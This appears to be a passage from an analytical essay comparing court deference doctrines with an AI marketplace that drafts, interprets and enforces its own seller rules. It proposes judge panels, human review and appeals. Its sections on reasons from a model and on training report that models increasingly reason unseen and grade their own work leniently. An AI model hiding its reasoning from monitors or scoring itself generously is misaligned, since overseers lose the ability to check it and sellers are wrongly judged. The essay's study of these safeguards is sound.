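When the Court decided *Kisor*, judges also deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes under *Chevron*, a 1984 case. The Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Federal Public Defender's *Brief for Petitioner* (2026) recounts the Court's holding that judges must use their own judgement to decide legal questions and find the single best meaning of a statute, even if an agency prefers another.

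*Loper Bright* didn't overrule *Kisor*, but its reasoning threatens Auer deference. Like *Chevron* deference, Auer deference rests on a presumption that Congress wanted agencies to resolve ambiguities, and the meaning of a regulation is a legal question, just as the meaning of a statute is. In *Kisor*, Gorsuch had relied on the same section of the Administrative Procedure Act that the Court later used against *Chevron*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court to Revisit Stinson Deference* (2026) discusses how far the principle of independent judgement now extends beyond agencies' readings of statutes.

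There are also reasons to treat the two doctrines differently. An agency writes its regulations but not its statutes, so Kagan's point about asking the author doesn't apply to statutes. Roberts described the two kinds of deference as distinct issues in 2019, and *Kisor* had already added conditions that limit the damage if an agency is wrong. For now, lower courts must keep applying *Kisor*, because only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions.

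If Auer deference does survive alone, an agency has a new reason to write vague regulations. It can no longer expect a court to defer to its reading of an unclear statute, but a court might still defer to its reading of a regulation that loosely restates the statute. The regulation would have to do more than repeat the statute, and it would have to be valid under the court's own reading of the statute. Still, Manning's original contrast between Congress and agencies has become sharper, because an agency's reading can now control the court only when the agency wrote the text.

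### The Sentencing Commission and the large magazine

The Supreme Court is considering a related question in *Beaird v. United States*. The US Sentencing Commission, an independent body within the judicial branch, writes guidelines that recommend a range of prison terms for each federal crime. Judges must consider the range but don't have to follow it. The Commission also publishes commentary that explains what the guidelines mean.

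The Commission therefore writes and interprets the rules, and the courts impose the sentences. This makes the case a useful test of how much power an author keeps when someone else enforces its rules.

One guideline recommends a longer sentence for certain people with a previous felony conviction if their gun can accept a "large capacity magazine". The guideline doesn't specify how many rounds count as large, but its commentary sets the threshold at more than 15. Kendrick Beaird had a Glock pistol whose standard magazine held 17. His recommended range would have been 51 to 63 months without the increase, but the trial judge considered the commentary binding and used a range of 63 to 78 months. The judge sentenced him to 72 months, nine months above the top of the lower range.

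In *Stinson v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to follow the commentary unless it was plainly wrong or inconsistent with the guideline, a test it borrowed from *Seminole Rock*. After *Kisor*, the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether *Kisor*'s limits also applied to the commentary. *The Devil Is in the Deference* lists six that continued to follow *Stinson*, and the Federal Public Defender cites four that adopted *Kisor*'s limits. The court in Beaird's case had gone furthest in the author's favour, holding that commentary controls even when a guideline is unambiguous.

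The choice of standard can change a person's sentence. In Jeffrey Havis's case, the Commission had used commentary to extend a guideline to attempted crimes, which the guideline didn't mention. An appeals court rejected the addition, and Havis was resentenced without one of his earlier convictions counting against him. Baker Donelson's *Supreme Court to Reconsider Deference to Sentencing Guidelines Commentary* notes that the disagreement matters particularly in cases about enhancements like Beaird's and the size of financial losses.

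### Three answers in *Beaird*

Beaird's lawyers argue that judges should not defer to the commentary at all. Their strongest point is that the commentary does not have to go through the procedure for changing a guideline. At least four of the Commission's seven members must vote for a guideline change, the public must have a chance to comment, and Congress gets 180 days to reject it. The statute requires none of this for commentary. If commentary controls what a guideline means, the Commission can avoid these steps by writing a vague guideline and filling in the details later. They quote Scalia's complaint from *Talk America* in support.

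They add that the stakes are higher in criminal cases. Courts traditionally resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, a principle called lenity, but a judge who defers to harsher commentary resolves that doubt against the defendant. If the Court wants to keep some deference, Beaird's lawyers ask it to apply *Kisor* and to count lenity among the tools a judge must try before deferring. Under that approach, harsh commentary would rarely control.

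The government also thinks *Kisor* should apply, but expects a different result. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States Supporting Vacatur* (2026) argues that commentary will often earn deference because it reflects the Commission's expertise. The Commission's own rules require four votes at a public meeting before it issues commentary, and commit it to seek public comment where practicable. It has also typically sent commentary to Congress. Beaird's lawyers reply that a body can abandon safeguards it adopted voluntarily. The government asked the Court to send the case back, but thought a new sentence for Beaird unlikely.

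Neither side defended the older rule, so the Court appointed a lawyer, Anthony Dick, to defend it (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Taps Ex-Alito Clerk To Defend Sentencing Deference*, 2026). According to a Department of Justice motion (2026), Dick argues that *Stinson* remains correct and that commentary should have controlling weight unless it is plainly wrong.

The justices heard the case on 13 October 2026. Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026), an openly opinionated account, describes Gorsuch as largely isolated. He warned that deference here would make "a pretty big hole" in *Loper Bright*, because other agencies would claim the same power for their own interpretations. He also asked whether this was a "topsy-turvy world where commentary is binding but the guidelines aren't".

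Roberts doubted that *Loper Bright* was relevant, since it concerned executive agencies reading statutes, while the Commission belongs to the judicial branch and gives advice that judges may reject. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson suggested that Gorsuch's real objection was to the system Congress had created. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reports that some justices also worried about thousands of prisoners asking for new sentences.

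Justice Samuel Alito asked how a judge without the commentary would decide what counts as "large." When Beaird's lawyer argued that an average gun shouldn't bring a longer sentence, Alito asked whether judges would have to survey every semi-automatic weapon to work out the average. He thought the threshold was essentially a policy choice for the Commission.

Alito's question exposes a weakness in the case for independent judgement. Judges can't derive 15 from the word "large" with a dictionary or rules of grammar, so judges working alone might choose 15, 17 or 20, and a defendant's sentence would depend on which judge heard the case. Someone has to choose a number, but the Commission could do that by putting "more than 15 rounds" in the guideline itself, where the full procedure applies. Likewise, the marketplace can write "48 hours" in its policy, and no court or appeals panel needs to defer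 to the AI's private understanding of "reasonable".

The Supreme Court's docket for *Kendrick Jarrell Beaird, Petitioner v. United States* (2025) showed no decision as of 2 December 2026. Baker Donelson expects one by June 2027. The question before the Court covers only the Commission's commentary, so the Court could decide the case without settling the future of Auer deference for ordinary agencies.

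### Holding an author to its reasons

A court can also review why an agency acted. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The Commission relied on principles it thought earlier court decisions had established. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the order, and refused to consider whether some other reason might. An agency has to defend its decision on the grounds it gave at the time.

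The Commission then reissued the order, this time relying on its own experience and the purposes of the statute, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. The managers gained nothing in the end, but this kind of review still constrains an agency. An agency that has to commit itself to a reason can't invent a new one whenever someone sues, and people can hold it to the same reason in the next case.

*State Farm* applied the same principle to a regulation. The justices rejected explanations that lawyers offered in court for the agency's failure to require airbags, because the agency had not given those explanations itself. Under *Kisor*, courts similarly do not defer to an interpretation that an agency adopts only to defend what it has already done.

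Review of this kind lets people without technical knowledge check people who have it. One of Kagan's examples is a drug regulation about whether joining a known molecule to another substance by a certain chemical bond creates a new "active moiety". Few judges could answer that, but a judge can check whether the agency considered the obvious alternative, answered the main objections and treated two similar drugs alike. Checking the procedure only partly replaces expertise, because an agency can follow every step and still be wrong about the chemistry. This kind of review works best when an expert opponent, such as a rival drug company, tells the judge what the agency missed.

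AI drafting could make this test harder to pass. Suppose the Department of Transportation uses Gemini to draft a rule that gives railways 30 days to repair a fault, and someone sues, asking why the limit isn't 60. If the model chose the number and no official asked why, any reason the Department gives in court comes too late. If the model also wrote an explanation, the Department adopted it by publishing it, along with any study the model misdescribed or objection it overlooked. Lee warned in 2026 that the push to use AI in rulemaking creates new legal risks for agencies. Ascher's advice not to use output that staff can't feasibly check is also good legal advice, because a court will judge the agency by that output.

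After *State Farm*, a long and detailed explanation was decent evidence that officials had spent months on a problem. A model can now produce one in minutes for almost any decision, and an equally polished one for the opposite decision. Judges who treat length and fluency as signs of careful thought will be too easily satisfied.

### Reasons from a model

If the marketplace's AI suspends a seller and explains why, a reviewer will want to know whether the explanation describes what produced the decision. Research from late 2026 gives reason for caution. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve difficult problems without showing their reasoning and have more control over the reasoning they do show. It also reported that nothing else can yet fully replace this visible reasoning as a way to monitor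 them. In a November OpenAI study, Wang and colleagues found that the capacity for unwritten reasoning closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

Courts can't directly observe officials' motives either. They usually judge the stated reason without asking whether it was sincere. But in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence suggested that officials had contrived it after deciding to add the question. The justices could reach that conclusion because they had emails and a timeline to compare with the official account.

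A reviewer can make the same kind of comparison with an AI's other decisions. If the AI claims it suspended a seller for taking more than 48 hours to reply, it should also have suspended other sellers who took that long, and it should clear this seller when only the reply time is changed to less than 48 hours. The test with 200 decided cases works the same way. An explanation that passes is useful even if it leaves out part of what happened inside the model, because sellers can use it to predict how the AI will treat them. The reviewer should reject an explanation that fails, however sensible it sounds.

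A second model could do much of this checking at low cost. It could search thousands of rulings, more than any human reviewer would have time to read, for cases that contradict the stated reason. But it should not make the final decision on whether a reason is good enough, because models often make the same mistakes, and a reviewer from the same family may be as lenient as the first model. The company should therefore have the second model cite specific past cases that a person can look up, not just report that the explanation seems sound.

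### *Kisor*'s conditions in the marketplace

*Kisor* doesn't apply to a private company's policy, but a marketplace could set up an appeals panel and tell it to use the same conditions. The case of the suspended seller shows how that would work.

The seller sent an automatic acknowledgement on Friday evening and a proper reply 66 hours later. The AI reads "a reasonable time" as 48 hours, counts weekends, and doesn't count the acknowledgement as an answer. If it excluded Saturday and Sunday, the delay would be 18 hours and the reply would be within the limit.

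The panel would begin with the policy. Suppose another clause tells sellers to "acknowledge complaints immediately". The drafter evidently distinguished acknowledging a complaint from answering it, so the panel can agree with the AI on that point without deferring to it. If nothing in the policy or its history settles whether weekends count, that part of the rule is ambiguous, and so is the number of hours.

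The AI's reading is probably reasonable. A customer might well expect an answer within two days, including at a weekend. A ten-minute limit would fail at this stage.

It's much less clear that the reading is official. If the AI produced it while deciding this case, it resembles a decision by one of the 100 members of the appeals board in Kisor. The AI may issue thousands of rulings a month, and another run of the same model might have excluded weekends. A reading should count as the company's position only if a person with authority approved it and the company published it.

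The AI's expertise gives it some support, but doesn't justify the 48-hour limit it chose. It has the response times of all 1,000 sellers, which an outside panel may lack. But in the earlier example, 900 of them reply within three days, so the data would support a 72-hour limit at least as well. Whether small businesses should have to work at weekends is a question of fairness, about which the AI has no special knowledge.

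The AI probably fails the last condition. If it excused a 66-hour delay in January, the seller had good reason to think such delays were acceptable, so a suspension in June is an unfair surprise. If the AI first mentioned the 48-hour limit when the seller appealed, the limit looks like a reason it found after the suspension.

The panel therefore has to decide for itself what the rule required in June. It might still conclude that 66 hours was too long. If the company had announced in May that replies were due within 48 hours, weekends included, the panel would have much better grounds for accepting that reading.

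Kagan's reasons for deference are also weaker for an AI than for an agency. A model in a new conversation has no memory of drafting the policy, and a newer version didn't draft it, so Gorsuch's comparison with the computer's latest user applies almost literally. Nobody elected the company. The best remaining argument is uniformity, because one AI can apply one reading to every seller in the world, but only if it gives the same answer each time. A cautious panel would consider the AI's explanation, as *Skidmore* recommends, and defer to it rarely or never.

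### What the reviewer needs

Each of these steps depends on information or authority that the company might not provide. Like anyone checking for drift, the reviewer needs the dated text of the rule and the version of the model that decided the case. An appeal also requires:

- **Past rulings on similar facts**, including cases in which the AI took no action. A file containing only suspensions would not reveal the seller whom the AI excused in January.
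- **The reasons the AI gave at the time**, stored where neither it nor the company can rewrite them. If the AI writes its explanation only after an appeal, the reviewer can't hold it to its original grounds.
- **The power to reverse the decision**, and to make the new reading stick.

The power to reverse a decision is the easiest of these to leave out, and the others achieve little without it. If a panel can only advise, the company will probably ignore its advice when following it would be expensive. Even a binding decision may have little effect if it covers only one seller. The company also has to put the panel's reading into the AI's instructions and test that the AI follows it, or the AI may return to the old reading in the next conversation. Gorsuch complained that agencies can do something similar on purpose, by adopting a new interpretation after a court has ruled and demanding deference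 to it.

Other sellers may have lost their accounts because of the same reading. If the AI suspended 100 of them by counting weekends, and the panel rejects that reading, the panel should probably reopen all 100 cases to be fair. Some justices in *Beaird* worried about this kind of burden, since each case there could require a new court hearing. The burden should be much smaller for the marketplace, because a computer can find every suspension that depended on weekend hours and recalculate the delay. People would then need to examine only the cases still in doubt.

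## Dividing the work between separate bodies or models

An appeals panel can correct the AI's reading of a rule only after a seller has lost an account. The marketplace could act earlier by barring the AI that wrote the rule from deciding cases under it. Lawyers call this separation of functions, which means giving rule-writing, prosecution and judgement to different people or bodies. US law requires only partial separation within agencies.

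### What US law separates

According to Justia's summary of the 1950 deportation case *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath*, one fundamental purpose of the Administrative Procedure Act was to reduce the harm that results when one person is both prosecutor and judge. The Act's section on adjudications therefore bars an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case from helping to decide it or advising whoever does, except openly as a witness or lawyer. It also bars the official who hears the evidence from working under the investigators' supervision.

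A similar ban at the marketplace would stop an AI that searches the complaint logs for late replies from advising the AI that orders suspensions. It would not stop the rule's author from doing either job, because the section separates prosecuting from judging but doesn't cover writing the rules. The section also exempts the heads of an agency, who may adopt a regulation, approve a prosecution under it and then decide the case.

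The Constitution doesn't generally require more than this. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a U.S. Supreme Court case, Wisconsin's medical board had investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, on suspicion of practising under another name, letting an unlicensed doctor operate at his clinic and splitting fees. It then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing because the board would be judging charges from its own investigation.

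The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It presumed officials are honest and required anyone who objects to a combination of jobs to show that "psychological tendencies and human weakness" make the risk of bias too high. The justices pointed out that a judge who issues an arrest warrant may also preside over the trial.

*Withrow* has limits that matter for the marketplace. The Court noted that it had found the risk of bias intolerable where a judge had money at stake in the outcome. A marketplace that judges complaints about its own goods is in roughly that position, although the constitutional rule doesn't bind a private company. The Court added in a footnote that when the law requires review of a decision, someone other than the person who made it must do the review.

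The presumption of honesty also has no obvious equivalent for a model. The Court had to presume something because nobody could measure the board's bias, but a developer can measure a model's bias and may find it as bad as GPT-5's leniency towards its own programs.

After the lower court's ruling, the Wisconsin board started assigning each investigation to one member and keeping the others away from it. An AI company can easily copy this by running the judge in a new conversation that contains the evidence but not the investigator's conclusions.

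The law has since moved towards more separation for some penalties. May and Myers (2026), in *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*, report that *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) extended the right to a jury trial to enforcement cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission and some other agencies had decided themselves.

### A separate judge who must accept the author's reading

For workplace safety, Congress went further than the Act. The Secretary of Labor writes the safety standards and cites employers who break them, while the independent Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission hears employers' challenges. *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991) shows how much power the rule-writer can keep under this arrangement.

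An inspector found that a steel company had given 28 employees respirators that fitted too loosely. The Secretary fined the company $10,000 under a regulation that required a "respiratory protection program". The Commission cancelled the citation because it thought the regulation covered only training and a different one covered fit. According to the Commission, the inspector had acknowledged that he or she may have cited the wrong standard. One might expect an independent judge to catch this kind of mistake.

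The Supreme Court nevertheless held that if the Secretary and the Commission both offer reasonable readings of an ambiguous regulation, courts should defer to the Secretary's. The Commission could still find the facts and reject a reading that was unreasonable or inconsistent with the text, but it could not substitute another reading just because it thought that reading was better. The Court did not decide whether the Secretary's reading was reasonable in this case.

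The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose the marketplace uses a rival developer's model as its judge, but instructs it to accept any reasonable explanation of the policy from the model that wrote it. The judge can then establish that a seller took 66 hours to reply, but the policy-writing model still decides whether that is too long. To separate interpretation as well, the company would have to let the judge interpret the policy independently.

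*Martin* gives employers some protection. The Court accepted that an employer may not have had adequate notice of a reading that the Secretary first announces in a citation. *Kisor* has since added conditions for deference. The *Martin* Court also stressed that its decision concerned only this statute, and that Congress may divide the powers differently elsewhere.

### Reasons to keep the jobs together

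The Court's reasons for siding with the Secretary are also good reasons for giving both jobs to one body. The Secretary wrote the standards and so is better placed to reconstruct their purpose. The Secretary also deals with far more workplaces, because the Commission sees only the citations that employers contest. A Senate committee had wanted one official to be responsible for both writing the rules and "seeing that they are workable", so that Congress would know whom to blame.

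The marketplace's AI might learn in the same way. If it handles every complaint, it could notice that many customers send incomplete order numbers and that sellers need an extra day to identify the parcel. A separate rule writer who never sees a case would learn this late, if at all. One AI can also apply a new rule within minutes and, if its verdicts are stable, interpret it the same way for every seller.

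Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, argues against treating "no man should be judge in his own case" as a fixed principle. In *Bonham's Case* (1610), a famous precedent for the maxim, an English judge objected that a college of physicians was both judge and party when it punished unlicensed doctors. But American law often departs from the maxim. Legislators set their own salaries, and federal judges rule on requests that they step aside for bias.

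The work can't be completely separated, since whoever has the last word also decides the limits of their own power. An outside judge may also be biased. James Landis, who defended the 1930s agencies that both wrote and enforced rules, thought courts would impose an earlier generation's political views on new laws.

Other departures save money or keep useful knowledge. In Vermeule's example, players at local tennis tournaments call their own lines in the early rounds because referees for every match would cost too much. Each player has some reason to be fair, since an opponent can retaliate, but that reason weakens as the match nears its end, and the calls get worse. A judge who already knows a case can decide a request to remove them from it faster than a newcomer could.

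Vermeule concludes that designers should add precautions until the drawbacks of the next one outweigh its benefits, and should consider precautions other than a new judge. For example, when the framers of the US Constitution worried that a majority in Congress would expel its opponents, they left the decision with Congress but required a two-thirds vote.

This is sound advice, but the tradeoffs are different for AI. A new human judge might need weeks to learn what the first one knows, while a second model can read the same file in seconds, so the argument from expertise is much weaker when the outsider is a model. However, the second model may also make the same mistakes as the first.

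### What shared mistakes do to a second opinion

Suppose the marketplace reviews 9,000 replies a month, of which 1,000 break the rule and 8,000 comply. Judge A and judge B are different models. Each misses 100 violations (10%) and wrongly flags 400 compliant replies (5%).

If their errors are independent, B misses 10% of the 100 violations that A misses, so both judges miss 10, or 1% of all violations. If B misses half of what A misses, both miss 50, or 5%. The table also shows wrongful objections under the same two assumptions.

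| | Independent errors | B repeats half of A's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that both judges miss | 10 | 50 |
| Compliant replies that both judges reject | 20 | 200 |
| Cases in which the judges disagree | 940 | 500 |

A person can review the cases where the two judges disagree, but nothing draws attention to a mistake that both make. The judges make 30 such mistakes if their errors are independent and 250 if they share half their errors. Judges who share errors also agree more often, so a company that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy would put more trust in the pair with more undetected mistakes.

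Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company, and more accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

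Goel and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Kim and colleagues, used a measure that also accounts for the probability a model gives each answer. They too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favour models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves. This apparent leniency can arise without favouritism, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one.

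More recently, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured shared errors among judges directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The three models come from different developers and were 91% to 93% accurate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models make exactly the same errors. The 5% in the marketplace example corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. At 0.56, two judges that each miss 10% of violations would both miss about 6% of them.

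Judging replies is a different task, so the marketplace's figure could be higher or lower. But the result makes 1% look very optimistic for two leading models.

### A different model or a panel as judge

Using a different model as the judge reduces favouritism towards the author's own work. The judge also has no access to what the author intended, so it must rely on the published text, much as a seller does. If the two models interpret that text differently, the company has found an ambiguity. But a different model doesn't reliably catch errors that most models make, and knowing who developed it doesn't help much in predicting whether it will. Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different leading developers shared errors about as much as three of Google's Gemini models did.

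A weaker model can be more independent. In the same study, the correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was only 0.07. However, the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. Based on these figures, a leading model and a small one would disagree on roughly 35% of pairs, and a person would have to settle each disagreement.

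A company might hope to avoid that work by adding more judges and taking a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority answer of 100 people as the truth. The study estimates how many independent judges would supply as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

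Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. However many judges were added, a panel with that correlation would never exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 effective votes.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Keeping only the best judge from each family didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar. Kohli estimates that ten people would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same questions. That is a reason to include people, although Kohli treats the annotators as interchangeable.

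A panel can also be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

Some evidence favors panels of AI judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product information for online shops. The panel was more accurate than any single judge, even though the 21 judges counted as only about 2.6 independent votes. A panel also reduced GPT-5's leniency in the earlier programming tests.

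A panel is therefore a reasonable defence against one model's favouritism, but its verdict is only weak evidence of the right answer. It uses several times as much computing as one judge. The company also needs cases with trusted answers to tell whether the panel beats its best member and how many errors the judges share. For a vague rule such as "a reasonable time", people may not agree on those answers, so the rule must be clearer before anyone can test the judges properly.

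### Control over the text

Finalizing a rule's text before any cases arise stops its author from fitting it to a particular seller. If the marketplace publishes a 48-hour limit on 1 March, it can't choose 60 hours in April in response to a competitor that took 66.

A fixed text doesn't help if the AI can reinterpret it. US agencies can avoid the U.S. Code's 30-day wait for new regulations in the same way, because interpretative rules are exempt from it. A fixed text also makes honest mistakes slower to correct. If the 48-hour rule punishes sellers during a postal strike, the company needs an emergency procedure, preferably one that can only relax the rule.

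A developer can take a similar precaution in training by making the model finish its rubric before it sees any answers. The model then can't choose criteria to suit a particular answer, although the developer would still need an outside standard.

A person should also approve the text. Caputo's *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws on administrative law to suggest that an AI could research a risk threshold for another AI system while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result. That person can remove vague or self-serving wording, and anyone who objects knows who is responsible. This safeguard fails if the person approves whatever the AI produces, which is likely when drafts arrive faster than anyone can read them.

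Reading the draft carefully may not be enough either, so the marketplace could have a manager decide 20 borderline cases under the draft before seeing the AI's verdicts. If the manager excuses a Friday-evening complaint and the AI doesn't, the manager has found a gap in the text while it is still easy to fix. The exercise might take an afternoon.

Public comment brings in facts that the manager and the AI lack. Sellers could explain that a small shop closes on Sundays, and customers could say how long they can wait for medicine. Caputo argues that people affected by a decision often have such local knowledge, and that an AI that makes governance decisions should have to consider and answer their views.

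Inviting comments on a proposed rule delays it by several weeks and takes staff time to read them. Sellers will probably write more comments than customers, since each seller has more to lose. The model that drafted the rule shouldn't summarise the objections. People can't usefully object to an interpretation that the company hasn't disclosed, so the proposal should include worked examples as well as the rule.

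### Appeals and doubtful cases

An outside appeal can correct a bad reading of a rule in an individual case, whether the cause is vague wording, bias or drift. The reviewer needs the records and powers described earlier, as well as secure employment, because a company that can dismiss reviewers at will can influence their decisions without overruling any of them. According to May and Myers, the US Supreme Court in 2026 ended most protection against dismissal for the heads of independent agencies, with a narrow exception for the Federal Reserve.

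Appeals can miss many cases in which the AI wrongly takes no action. A suspended seller will complain, but when the marketplace's AI excuses its own late reply, it issues no penalty, so there may be nothing to appeal. The workplace safety commission has a similar limitation, since it sees only the citations that employers contest. Letting customers appeal would help, as would having people check a sample of cases in which the AI took no action, but both cost far more per case than a review by another model.

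The company could also resolve doubts against whoever wrote the rule, as courts often do when they read an ambiguous contract clause against the party that drafted it. This resembles lenity in criminal law, but the reason for it is that the drafter could have written more clearly. If it is unclear from the policy whether weekends count, the seller who took 66 hours keeps the account, while a reply from the marketplace that is doubtful in the same way counts as late.

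This removes the reward for vagueness. In the earlier drafting example, a vague rule left the author worse off than a precise one if courts never upheld the author's new readings. It also helps when the author is careless, because the company can see from each doubtful case where to improve the text.

However, someone other than the author has to decide whether a rule is really in doubt, or the author can declare every rule clear. Sellers will also look for doubts to exploit. And a badly written rule may make customers, who didn't write it either, wait longer for an answer. The company could compensate them, so that the party that could have prevented the delay pays for it.

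The table compares these divisions by the danger each one addresses. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, since no experiment has compared all seven divisions.

| Division | Vague or exploitable rules | Leniency towards itself | Drift | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different model as judge | Slight help, if disagreements lead to clearer text | Helps with favouritism, less with shared errors | Little help | A second model, and people to settle disagreements |
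| Panel from several families | Slight help | More help, but far from complete | Some help, if the company replaces one judge at a time | Several models and a set of trusted cases |
| Text fixed beforehand | Stops rules aimed at a known case | Some help | None if readings can change | Slower repairs |
| People approve the text | Helps if they test it on cases | Little help | Helps only if they approve new readings too | Staff time |
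| Public comment | Helps | Little help | Helps only if it covers new readings | Weeks of delay |
| Outside appeal | Some help, after the harm | Misses cases that nobody appeals | Helps when records exist | Expert time for each case |
| Doubts go against the author | Removes the reward for vagueness | Helps in doubtful cases | Helps where the text is unclear | Some real violations go unpunished |

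No single way of dividing the work protects well against all three dangers. The useful combination that requires the least effort is probably a person who tests the rules on cases, a judge that didn't write them, and an appeal for anyone who receives a serious penalty.

### A design for the marketplace

The marketplace could keep its AI as the drafter and arrange the rest of the work as follows:

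1. **Drafting.** The AI proposes a rule, such as "send a reply that addresses the complaint within 48 hours, including weekends". A rival developer's model looks for loopholes, and a named manager decides 20 borderline cases before approving the text.
2. **Publication.** The company publishes the rule with examples, including one of an automatic acknowledgement that doesn't count. Sellers and customers have 30 days to comment. The final rule applies only to complaints that arrive after it takes effect.
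3. **Judging.** An ordinary program calculates the delay. Two models from different developers, neither of which wrote the rule, decide whether the message addresses the complaint. They see the published text and examples but not the sender's name or the drafting notes.
4. **Doubtful cases.** A person decides whenever the judges disagree. If that person finds the rule unclear, the seller gets a warning and keeps the account, and the company clarifies the text for future cases.
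5. **Appeal.** Suspended sellers can go to a reviewer from outside the company who serves a fixed term and can reverse the decision. Customers can do the same when the judges clear the marketplace's own reply.
6. **Auditing.** People rejudge a sample of cleared cases, and both models decide a fixed set of old cases again after every update.

As a rough estimate from the earlier figures, if the two judges share half their errors, they would disagree on 500 of the 9,000 replies a month. A person spending ten minutes on each would need about 83 hours to settle them. If that person made no mistakes, the company would suspend 1,150 sellers, 200 of them wrongly, and miss 50 violations.

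Suppose 120 of the 200 wrongly suspended sellers appeal, along with 95 of the 950 who were rightly suspended. At half an hour each, the 215 appeals take about 108 hours. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, 80 wrongful suspensions remain. A single judge with no appeal would have left 400 wrongful suspensions and missed 100 violations instead of 50.

The whole arrangement takes about 190 hours of human work a month, a little more than one full-time job, not counting any auditing. That is roughly 36 minutes for each wrongful suspension it prevents. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the actual figure would be higher.

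Only 50 of the 7,850 replies that the judges and the first reviewer clear are violations, so a random audit sample of 300 would contain about two violations. The auditors would learn more by choosing delays close to 48 hours and the marketplace's own replies. They should check the marketplace's replies with particular care, because its writing style may be recognizable even when the sender's name is hidden.

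The company still controls much of this system because it chooses the models, pays the reviewer and can amend the policy. An outside body could appoint the reviewer, but only if the company agreed or a law required it.

### When one system can do all three jobs

Thirty-six minutes is reasonable if a suspension costs a seller a month's income, but excessive if the AI only sends reminders to slow sellers. The case for separation is strongest when the penalty is severe or hard to reverse, when the operator gains from the outcome, and when the people affected can't easily leave. A marketplace that suspends its own competitors may meet all these conditions, and a government agency that used AI to withdraw benefits or licences would meet most of them. Caputo suggests that people may need to keep some decisions largely for themselves, such as those on critical risk thresholds and autonomous AI in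 the military.

Urgent cases need a compromise. If a seller seems to be collecting payments for goods that don't exist, the marketplace's AI should be able to freeze the account at once, even under a rule it wrote itself. The freeze should expire after a few days unless someone else confirms it. Otherwise the company could call every case urgent and avoid the separate judge.

It is acceptable for one AI to both write and enforce rules where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. An AI could write a style guide for internal reports and flag the sentences that break it, because an author who disagrees can ignore the flag. It could also write and apply a rule that an ordinary program can check completely, such as a limit on file size, because such a rule leaves almost nothing to interpret.

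Letting one model both write and apply the rules needs a stricter test in training than the low visible stakes suggest. When a model scores its own answer too generously, no one loses an account, but the reward can change how the model later treats millions of people. A developer can reasonably let one model write and apply rubrics for mathematics or programming, where known answers reveal a bad rubric, as long as the model can't change those answers. For medical advice or ethics, the developer should at least have people regularly score a sample of answers without seeing the model's rubric, and stop the training if their scores fall while the model's scores rise.
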